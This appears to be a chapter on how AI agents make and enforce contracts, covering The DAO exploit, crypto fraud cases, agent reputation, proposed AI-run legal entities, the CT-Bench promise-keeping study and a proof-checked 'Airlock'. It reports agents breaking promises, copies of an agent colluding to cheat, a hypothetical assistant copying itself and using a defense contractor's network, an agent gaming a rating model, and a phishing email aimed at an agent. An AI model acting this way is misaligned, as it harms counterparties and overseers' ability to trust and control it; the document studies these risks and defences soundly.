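The Legal Context Protocol records which written terms two agents accepted, but people can still disagree about what those terms mean. One way to avoid that is to have no written terms and make a program the whole agreement. In 2016, more than 10,000 people put money into The DAO, a fund that worked this way.

### The fund and its flaw

The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was run by a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes transfers automatically when its conditions are met. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single owner can change it. The DAO used the Ethereum blockchain, whose currency is ether.

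*Making Mistakes with Machines* (Dhanoa, 2021) describes The DAO as in effect a venture capital firm. The German startup Slock.it wrote The DAO's code. Investors paid ether for tokens, which let them vote on the projects the fund would finance. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2017 report on The DAO, the sale ran from April 30 to May 28, 2016, and raised about 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million. Dhanoa puts this at roughly 15% of all the ether on the network.

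The fund's website explained in plain English how the fund worked, but under its terms the explanation was for educational purposes only. If an investor found a conflict between the explanation and the code, the code would control.

A member who disagreed with the others could leave and take her share of the ether into a new fund. The DAO's program sent the ether first and reduced her balance afterwards. If she used a program of her own to receive the payment, that program could request the same withdrawal again before the first one had finished. Her balance would not have been reduced yet, so the DAO's program would pay again.

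Soon after the sale closed, while more than fifty projects were waiting for a vote, one of The DAO's creators announced a vulnerability in Ethereum smart contracts, described a fix and wrote that no DAO funds were at risk. Less than a week later, on June 17, an unknown attacker began draining the fund and took about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the total.

The next day, someone claiming to be the attacker posted an open letter, saying they had studied the code, noticed that it rewarded members for leaving, and joined on those terms. Nobody established who wrote the letter, but its reading of The DAO's terms is hard to fault.

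The code kept the attacker from moving the ether out of the new fund for several weeks, while Ethereum's developers and users argued about what to do. On July 20, most of the network switched to software that moved the fund's ether, including what the attacker had taken, to an address where investors could claim it back. A minority refused and kept running the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's withdrawal still stands.

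### A contract that nobody could breach

The DAO had solved one of the problems that ContractSim exposed. When a program makes a payment automatically, a customer's agent can't keep the last $6. But the DAO's code was still incomplete, and running the contract automatically made the gaps harder to see.

The coal contract in Hart's example had no term about ash, so a judge could at least see that something was missing. A program has a response to every request, including those its programmers never imagined, and it carries out accidental responses just as it does intended ones. Dhanoa describes a programmer who buys thirteen loaves of bread after a spouse asks for one and adds, "If they have eggs, pick up a dozen."

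Suppose the pump company had put its $40,000 into a smart contract that would pay the supplier if it delivered the parts within ten days. The programmer would have had to choose whether the contract checked the shipping date or the arrival date. If it checked the shipping date, it would have paid the supplier. The pump company could still argue that "delivery" meant arrival, but it would have to sue to get the money back rather than refuse to pay.

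Dhanoa uses the scholar J.G. Allen's model of a contract as a stack of layers. A paper contract consists of the words people spoke while negotiating, the text they wrote, and the legal rules that supply terms and guide interpretation. In a smart contract, code supplements or replaces the text. The DAO's terms gave the code priority over every description of it, but the legal rules remained. An investor who knew the attacker's name could have asked a judge to apply them.

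She would have had a good argument on knowledge, because The DAO's attacker must have known that the fund's designers never meant it to pay the same share repeatedly. In *Quoine*, by contrast, the judges had to work out what a programmer had in mind when he chose a price. Assumption of risk would have been harder for her. Dhanoa suggests that judges borrow from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* and first ask whether the person using a smart contract had assumed the risk of how it would run. Someone who agrees that the code overrides its description has probably assumed the risk of ordinary bugs.

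The duty of good faith might have helped her more. The withdrawal procedure existed so that members could leave with their own money. Using it to take everyone else's money defeats that purpose, even if the code allows it.

No court tested any of this, because nobody knew whom to sue. Even if a judge had ruled for the investors, the attacker would have had to cooperate, since there was no bank the judge could order to reverse the transfer. The investors got their ether back because thousands of people agreed to change the software they ran.

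That was a political decision, and Ethereum's users could make it because so much of their currency was in one program. They would be very unlikely to install new software to reverse a pump company's payment for late parts. The delay in the code also mattered, because if the attacker had been able to sell the ether on the first day, returning it to the investors would have meant taking it from whoever had bought it.

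### Mango Markets and the meaning of "borrow"

In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a lending and trading platform run by smart contracts, and unlike in the DAO case, prosecutors knew whom to charge.

Mango's users could borrow cryptocurrency against the value of their holdings. Eisenberg traded with himself to drive up the price of Mango's own token, MNGO, and then borrowed against his inflated position. Prosecutors said he never intended to repay. He called it a successful and legal trading strategy. In 2024, a jury in New York convicted him of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud.

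In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence didn't show that he had deceived anyone. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes his reasoning. Mango had no terms of service and hadn't required users to promise repayment. It used "just the word 'borrow'", which in his view could as easily have been "access collateral". Eisenberg hadn't lied about his collateral either, since the platform measured its value itself.

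Prosecutors filed their appeal brief on December 22, 2025. They argued that borrowing ordinarily implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid the loan. They also compared Mango's program to the software banks use to approve loans. People controlled the program and could change or pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades. No ruling on the appeal has turned up, so it is probably still pending. Eisenberg is in prison on a separate conviction for possessing child sexual abuse material.

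The acquittal has less bearing on contract law than it might seem to, because a prosecutor has to prove deception beyond reasonable doubt, while a lender who sues for repayment needs to show only that the borrower more likely than not promised to repay. Under the objective theory, she could rely on what a reasonable user would take "borrow" to mean, and the user guide would help her a good deal.

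Still, the judge had identified a real feature of Mango's design. A bank asks borrowers to sign a promise to repay because it may have to sue them. Mango's designers had less reason to obtain such a promise because they relied on collateral, which their program could sell if its value fell too far. When the collateral turned out to be nearly worthless, the platform had no clear promise to enforce.

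A trader who feeds a smart contract a price from another market remains subject to that market's rules, whatever the contract's code allows. Prosecutors had also accused Eisenberg of manipulating the token's price on other exchanges. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge assessed this conduct by its effect on the wider market, and that what Mango's own software allowed was irrelevant.

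### Tricking a bot

A second case is closer to a dispute between two AI agents because the targets were trading bots. James and Anton Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at MIT, took $25 million from three bot owners in 12 seconds. The bots watched for other people's pending purchases on Ethereum, bought the same coin just before each one, and sold it immediately afterwards to profit from the rise in price.

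DL News' *Court dispatch* describes how the brothers used this against them. They set up more than a dozen validators, the computers that add new blocks of transactions to Ethereum. When the network chose one of these to add the next block, the brothers placed orders as bait, and the bots committed $25 million to coins that few people trade. The brothers then submitted an invalid signature, which made other software reveal the block's contents early. They replaced their purchase with a sale, leaving the bots with coins they couldn't resell.

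A jury failed to reach a verdict in 2025. At a 2026 hearing, a defense lawyer compared the case to Eisenberg's because neither Ethereum nor the software that revealed the block had terms of service. The prosecutor replied that nearly every step had been a trick aimed at those particular bots, and that the software was designed, according to its specifications, to stop validators from changing blocks. The bots' owners had testified that they would never have allowed the trades if they had known what would happen.

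Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether the penalty that Ethereum had charged the brothers for the invalid signature worked like a rule. The lawyer called it merely a "disincentive". A caterer's agent in ContractSim could have argued the same about the $1 deduction for skipping a delivery. In an ordinary contract, a judge can decide whether a charge is the price of doing something or a penalty for something the parties had forbidden, but software that only collects the charge treats the two alike.

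Clarke acquitted the brothers on November 16, 2026. She found that wire fraud requires a lie and that the brothers had not lied while carrying out their plan, according to *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that retells a Bloomberg report. She did not decide whether their conduct was ethical or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not invoked.

Both acquittals came from trial judges in the same federal court, and neither binds other judges. But they suggest that a company whose AI agent falls into a trap can't count on fraud law if nobody made a false statement. The company could still bring a contract claim for mistake or bad faith if it could show it had a contract with the people who set the trap.

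### How common are these disputes?

The DAO and the two prosecutions are well known because so much money was at stake, so they don't show how often code differs from what people intended. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many smart-contract disputes arise from an unclear specification and how many from a failure to perform.

Such a count would be easy to misread. If software makes every payment automatically, there will be few disputes about missed payments, so unclear specifications will account for a larger share of disputes even if programmers specify deals as carefully as lawyers do.

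It is easier to predict how disputes will change than how much they will change. Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, a draft technical standard for disputes over deals between AI agents, argues that proof of what an agent did shifts disputes to what the specification meant, rather than ending them. The draft separates cases that a program can settle, such as whether an agent's authority had expired, from cases that need an arbitrator, such as when work meets every formal requirement but is unfit for its purpose.

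Stone works for SwarmSync.AI, which would choose the arbitrators, so the company has an interest in the argument. But The DAO supports it. The records of the attacker's withdrawals were complete and accurate, yet they did not help anyone decide whether the attacker was entitled to the money.

### Code with a text beside it

An arbitrator needs something to compare the code with, and a Ricardian contract provides it by joining legal prose to machine-readable data or code. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian contract* traces the idea to Ian Grigg, who introduced it in 1996 as part of the Ricardo payment system. Two years earlier, Nick Szabo had coined the term "smart contract" for software that automates a contract's performance.

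If The DAO had been a Ricardian contract, its prose might have limited each departing member to her own share. The attacker could still have drained the fund, but would have found it much harder to present the flaw as a term of the deal.

The two versions may conflict, so the parties need a clause that says which one prevails. The DAO had one, and it favored the code. A clause that favors the prose gives a judge or arbitrator a basis for correcting the result, but someone must still be able to return the money. The parties also have to write the prose carefully, because adding "delivery in ten days" to the pump company's smart contract would bring back the original ambiguity.

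### The logo contract

On June 18, 2026, the companies ClawBank and Shodai announced that two AI agents had negotiated, signed and carried out a Ricardian contract. The deal was for a logo and had one milestone, according to *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents*. The agents signed through an ordinary electronic signature service and linked the agreement to a Shodai smart contract, which executes when the milestone is met.

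The announcement is documented, but the account of the negotiation and the claim that this was the first such contract both come from the companies. iProfesional's *Por primera vez, agentes de IA negociaron y firmaron un contrato* (2026) reports their statement that the agents themselves settled the work, price, deadlines and conditions for accepting the logo. ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, said that the negotiation was not a scripted demonstration and that he had given the agents one goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something.

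Even if all of this is accurate, it is weak evidence that AI agents can protect opposing interests. ClawBank had developed both agents, and Conder's goal rewarded them for making any deal, good or bad.

The companies describe the agents as incorporated, which means that each agent acted for a company, and that company, not the software, could be a party to the contract. ClawBank had earlier announced that another of its agents, Manfred, had set up a US company on its own and obtained a tax number and a bank account. According to the blog Rentier Digital, Conder signed as that company's guarantor. If so, someone with a claim against the company could also pursue him. Without a guarantor, a new company set up by an AI agent may have too few assets to be worth suing.

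A logo is also hard to specify. A program can check whether a file arrived on time and in the right format, but not whether it is the logo the buyer had in mind. If the milestone was only delivery of a file, the smart contract would have paid even if the logo was bad.

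## Enforcing promises between agents with no reputation to lose

A client who dislikes a logo usually asks the designer for another, and a designer who hopes for more work usually makes it. This relational enforcement depends on people recognizing each other the next time they deal, but an AI agent may no longer exist by then.

### Business without lawyers

In 1963, the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay published *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, based on interviews with 68 business people and lawyers, mostly from companies with plants in Wisconsin. He found that companies often planned their deals loosely and seldom used the law to settle disputes. A maker of printed packaging checked samples of its orders from four years in the 1950s and found that in about 60% to 75% of them, it had no contract or had never agreed on terms with the customer, even though it couldn't sell packaging printed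 for one customer to anyone else.

Macaulay asked ten purchasing agents about canceling orders, and all ten expected to be able to cancel if they covered the seller's major expenses. Sellers could often have legally claimed their lost profit as well, but they rarely did, because they wanted the next order and didn't want a reputation for suing customers.

Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes how New York's diamond dealers used reputation to enforce deals, even between people who barely knew each other. Dealers often sold valuable stones on a handshake, and members of their club took disputes to its own arbitrators. If a dealer ignored a decision, the club posted a notice for other members and informed diamond exchanges abroad, which could make it very hard for him to trade anywhere. A dealer could therefore trust a stranger, as long as the club would hear about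 a breach and knew whose name to post.

### When a promise is worth keeping

Suppose a party could gain g once by breaking a promise, but the other side would then never deal with it again. Each future deal would have earned it v. As in ContractSim, δ is what a dollar from the next deal is worth to it today. The lost deals are worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ) times v. Keeping the promise therefore pays if

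g ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × v

This is ContractSim's condition for rational compliance, written another way.

Say an agent could gain $500 by withholding a payment, each future deal is worth $100 to it, and its discount factor δ is 0.95. The future deals are worth 0.95/0.05 × $100, or $1,900, so the agent should pay.

Now suppose the agent has only an 80% chance of surviving to the next deal under an identity its partner recognizes, because its company might replace it with another model or restart it under a new name. A dollar from the next deal is now worth 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 cents. The future deals are worth 0.76/0.24 × $100, or about $317, so the agent gains more by withholding the $500. The chance of survival would have to be at least 88% for the promise to hold.

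A deposit could make up the difference. If the agent had left $200 with a third party and would lose it by withholding the payment, the breach would cost it about $517, and paying would again be the better choice.

The formula assumes that an agent that cheats can't come back under a new name. If it could, and still got the same deals, it would lose nothing by cheating. Partners could protect themselves by giving newcomers only small orders, but honest newcomers would lose business too.

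### Whose reputation counts

In the overnight pump deal, the agents' reputations hardly matter. If the buyer's agent withheld a payment, the supplier would blame the pump company, and replacing the agent wouldn't restore the company's reputation. If the company has a 99% chance of still being in business at each new deal, the limit in the example rises from $317 to about $1,580.

This works only if the supplier knows which company it is dealing with and the agent takes the company's future into account. ContractSim's agents often didn't consider that future until someone told them that a breach could lose them later contracts.

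A model can have a reputation too. If suppliers noticed that agents running on one model tended to withhold the final payment, they might demand cash in advance from everyone who used that model, including companies whose agents always paid. No single user has much reason to protect a reputation that thousands share, but the model's developer does.

The hardest case is an agent that nobody can connect to a company. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheaper agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because her network has been using a defense contractor's connection. The cheaper agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the route.

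Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties each action to a human principal, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting entities with stable goals, so that the law can reward or punish the right one. They think both are necessary, because even a careful principal often can't predict or watch everything its agent does. Similarly, when a Walmart employee commits a crime of his own, the law can hold him liable as well as, or instead of, Walmart.

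A thought experiment about identical twins, Anna and Betty, shows why thick identification is difficult. If Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment won't deter Betty. But if both are happy whenever either one succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did, and the law has to treat them as one person. Copies of a trading agent could exploit the same difficulty, with one copy cheating suppliers while another keeps a clean record and shares the profit.

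Thin identification is usually enough for contracts between established companies. A supplier that can find a solvent buyer doesn't need to know how many agents took part in the purchase. Thick identification matters more when the principal has no money, is out of reach or could not have prevented the breach.

### Giving the agent something to lose

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with an "A-corp", a corporation that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and every action in its name would need a secure digital certificate. The certificate could be traced to the A-corp's owners, which solves the problem of thin identification.

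Thick identification is supposed to emerge over time. An AI agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goal, whatever that goal is. An agent that controls an A-corp's resources would therefore have reason to share them only with agents that want the same things, and to obey the law to avoid losing them in a lawsuit. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. The survivors would act like single traders with stable goals, and a partner could judge them by their past conduct.

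This argument assumes that agents plan beyond the current deal. An agent whose only goal is to get the most out of one eleven-week contract has little use for an A-corp's money in week 12. The owners could also let a disgraced A-corp fail and register another. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), a post about their paper, the three scholars call for public ownership records, which would at least let a supplier look up what happened to the owners' previous companies. They criticize a bill that Argentina's government sent to its Congress on May 29 for omitting such records. The bill would make an automated company liable for harm its agents cause, but without registries or ownership disclosure, a victim may not be able to tell whose agents they were.

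Shruti Rajagopalan thinks legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. In the abstract of her paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she points out that the law has recognized nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. But each has acted through human officeholders, whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp has human owners but no human in charge of its decisions. Her objection is serious because many of the doctrines that cause trouble for AI agents, such as mistake and ratification, need a person whose knowledge a court can examine.

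### Delaware's draft

Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, may test something similar. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, July 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, that an AI agent would manage. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which is leading the project with the state, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

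An AIC could own property, take on debts, sue and be sued. Its sole owner, called its member, could be a person or a company. The member would have to keep the AIC adequately funded but would not be liable for its debts, except in cases such as fraud or willful lawbreaking. AICs could operate only in a supervised 30-month trial.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill of June 2, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), makes up for an AIC's lack of reputation partly through financial requirements. An AIC's assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum set by the Secretary of State, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash. If the minimum were $50,000, an AIC that owed $200,000 would need more than $250,000 in assets. A supplier could collect from those assets even if the AIC never meant to trade again.

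The bill also addresses the problem of knowledge in *Quoine*. It presumes that an AIC knows any fact that its AI agent holds or "can derive from the structure, abilities, and training" of the agent. It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. If the pump company were an AIC and its agent had noted that the supplier's $4 quote was probably missing a zero, a judge would start by presuming that the company knew this, even though the manager was asleep. The rule might apply even without the note, since the agent could have worked out the error from last month's price. This presumption of knowledge is very broad, because a capable model can derive an enormous number of facts that it never considers.

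The trial would do less to help reputations form. Before a deal, an AIC would have to tell the other side when its trial was due to end, and no trial could last more than 24 months. A known end date weakens the incentive to keep promises, because neither side has later business to lose by breaking the final deal. If both sides expect a breach in that deal, they also have little future business to protect in the one before it. The AIC would have to disclose its member's name, though, and the member's reputation could outlast the trial.

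The bill would also exempt records the state collects about participants from Delaware's public-records law, and passing a complaint to another agency wouldn't make it public. The diamond dealers' club, by contrast, posted notices because its members needed to know whom to avoid.

The bill has not become law. On November 19, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported that nobody had yet introduced it in the state legislature. Its main drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that the liability shield was companies' incentive to take part. A state representative said that legislators wouldn't consider the bill until 2027. *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked the governor for documents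 about the bill on October 26. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thought the shield looked too generous.

### Promises on a game board

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* uses a test called CT-Bench to show what AI agents do when they can make promises but have no future business to protect. Wyse and colleagues had two agents, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board from one corner to the opposite one. Each move uses up a chip of the square's color. Red starts with fourteen red chips and Blue with fourteen blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the green corners. An agent that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and one that doesn't gets nothing.

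The 80 boards come in three types. On 20 "independent" boards, each agent can reach the goal alone. On 20 "mutually dependent" boards, each needs two chips from the other. On the 40 "asymmetric" boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs help.

In the main version, the agents can't simply swap chips. Red can promise to supply a chip when Blue steps on a red square, in return for Blue's promise to supply one when Red steps on a blue square, but either can refuse when the time comes. An agent that has already used its partner's chips to reach the goal gains nothing by supplying chips for the partner's last moves, much like the ContractSim customer that had received all its food.

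The researchers then let the agents negotiate one of three contracts before the first move:

- In a squares contract, the agents list the squares each will pay for. A judge model turns the list into code, and the game collects the chips automatically. An agent that can't pay scores zero.
- In a points contract, each agent can promise the other up to 20 of its own points if it finishes. The game transfers them at the end, so each may gain from the other's success.
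- In a plain-language contract, the agents also agree on squares, but nobody turns the agreement into code. The judge model rereads the whole negotiation at every move and decides whether the agreement covers it.

Each of six models from 2025 or earlier played against a copy of itself, with instructions to be selfish and to cooperate only if it would strictly benefit.

| Contract | Games in which both agents finished | Points earned, as a share of the maximum | Non-binding promises broken |
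|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 77% | 32% |
| Squares, in code | 79% | 89% | 29% |
| Points, in code | 62% | 78% | 30% |
| Squares, in plain language | 57% | 75% | 33% |

Models varied widely around these averages. Without a contract, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises and Qwen-3-30B, a small open model, broke 94%. An agent that knew only the name of its partner's model would have had a good idea of whether to trust it.

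The squares contract helped most when agents needed help. On mutually dependent boards, it raised the share of games in which both finished from 61% to 79%. On asymmetric boards, Blue's average score rose by 68%, while Red's didn't change significantly. Red could have charged for its help but usually failed to. In 49% of the asymmetric contracts, the two agents promised to cover the same number of squares. They bargained harder over points. On 39% of the asymmetric boards, the points contract promised points to only one of them. Contracts made little difference on independent boards, where the agents mostly did well without them.

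When the researchers let agents swap chips on the spot, the squares contract raised the share of games in which both agents finished by only six percentage points, from 65% to 71%. The gain was larger in the main version, which suggests that the contract helped mostly by making promises binding.

In GPT-4.1's games against Qwen-3-30B on the mutually dependent boards, Qwen kept 6 of its 133 promises when there was no contract. GPT-4.1 scored zero on average when it moved first and about 3 points when it moved second. With a squares contract, it averaged 54 points moving first and 48.5 moving second. Qwen's scores rose too, so it also benefited from being unable to break its promises.

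### Why the plain-language contract did badly

On mutually dependent boards, only 46% of the games with a plain-language contract ended with both agents at the goal, which was worse than having no contract. The judge model wasn't the main problem. Of 1,155 moves that it allowed under a contract, it was wrong about only three, each time confusing a square with a nearby one. (That check couldn't reveal moves it wrongly refused.)

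The agents' plain-language contracts also covered about as many squares as their contracts in code, roughly 2.6 per game. But the agents needed four chips from each other, so either kind of contract was usually incomplete, and they had to make further promises to finish. They proposed 3.0 of these promises per game and accepted 1.4 when the contract was in code, but proposed only 1.4 and accepted 0.7 when it was in plain language. When they turned down a trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time with plain language and 74% with code. They treated an incomplete contract as if it covered everything, whereas the companies Macaulay studied treated even a signed contract as something they could adjust.

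Each game was a single encounter, so CT-Bench can't show whether agents would build trust over many deals. The penalty for being unable to pay was also unusually harsh. Courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed penalty far larger than the loss, so a real contract might not deter breaches as strongly.

### Checking an action before it happens

Arbel and colleagues want to give AI agents a reason to keep their promises, but Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, would rather make it impossible for agents to break them. They argue that giving an agent legal obligations wouldn't by itself make it care about them, and that compensation can't undo every harm.

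In their design, the agent works inside a sealed software environment called the Airlock. The Airlock holds whatever the contract assigns to it, such as money or documents, and the agent can affect the outside world only through tools the contract allows. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will keep every clause of the contract true. The Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof with a small program and runs the action only if the proof is correct.

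A proof is easy to check even when it is hard to find, like the solution to a puzzle. The agent finds the proof, and others can check it without trusting the agent's reasoning.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract says that:

- spending, including fees, must never exceed €2,000;
- the family's passport may go only to the consulate;
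- every hotel must have a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an AI model, using a prompt that both sides fixed when they signed.

The Airlock also holds a €300 fee for the agency. It releases the money once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or thirty days pass first, the family gets the fee back.

The agency's agent isn't trustworthy. It tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the booking. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. It then finds the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, and books a night for €900. Later, the agent receives an email telling it to send the passport to a false address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock doesn't have to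 detect the bribe or recognize the email as an attack.

Suppose the agent next wants to spend €1,000 on the second night. It has to prove that the total will stay within €2,000 whatever the booking service replies, which it can do because €900 and €1,000 make €1,900. If it then tried to spend €200 on the third night, the total would be €2,100, so the claim it had to prove would be false. The contract doesn't need a separate limit for each night, so the agent can divide the budget as it likes.

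Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the clauses hold at every moment for any agent, including a malicious one, and formalized the work in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The guarantee still depends on the proof checker and the Airlock's software working correctly, and on the tools matching their descriptions. For example, a hotel's system could confirm a room that doesn't exist, leaving the family without a room even though the proof is correct.

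### What a proof can't supply

This kind of enforcement replaces reputation well for payments. If the Airlock held a catering customer's money and released it on proof of delivery, the caterer would get paid even if the customer's agent was new and due for deletion the next day.

But the Airlock can only prevent actions, so it can't make an agent perform. If the pump supplier's agent did nothing, the contract would expire and the buyer would get its money back, but its assembly line would have stood idle. To cover that loss, the two companies would have to agree on an amount in advance and have the supplier deposit it.

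The clauses also have to express what the parties want, because the Airlock, like The DAO's code, carries out an agreement exactly as written. Suppose the family adds a clause requiring a return flight on the right dates. The agent books a flight to Milan and three nights at a well-rated hotel in Rome, all within €2,000. Every clause holds, so the Airlock accepts the bookings and, once the visa arrives, pays the agency its €300, even though the flight and hotel are in different cities. Even the original contract requires only some hotel on each night, so it would allow a different city every night.

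A human travel agent would notice that the hotel was in the wrong city. If she missed the mistake, she would probably rebook the hotel, because she would want the family to come back next summer. Reputation is most useful for unwritten expectations like these, which a proof can't enforce.

Ciliberto and colleagues let contracts refer questions that have no precise formula to an AI model that the parties choose in advance, as this contract does for hotel ratings. The family could have such a model read the full itinerary before the agency collects its fee and decide whether a reasonable family would accept it. That would probably catch the hotel in Rome. But the contract treats the model's verdict as the truth, so the agency's agent would have a reason to write an itinerary that persuades the model.

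The agency could also still be disloyal in some cases. If the Belvedere improved its rating to 7, it would meet the family's minimum, and the agent could book it for the commission even if a better hotel were available at the same price.
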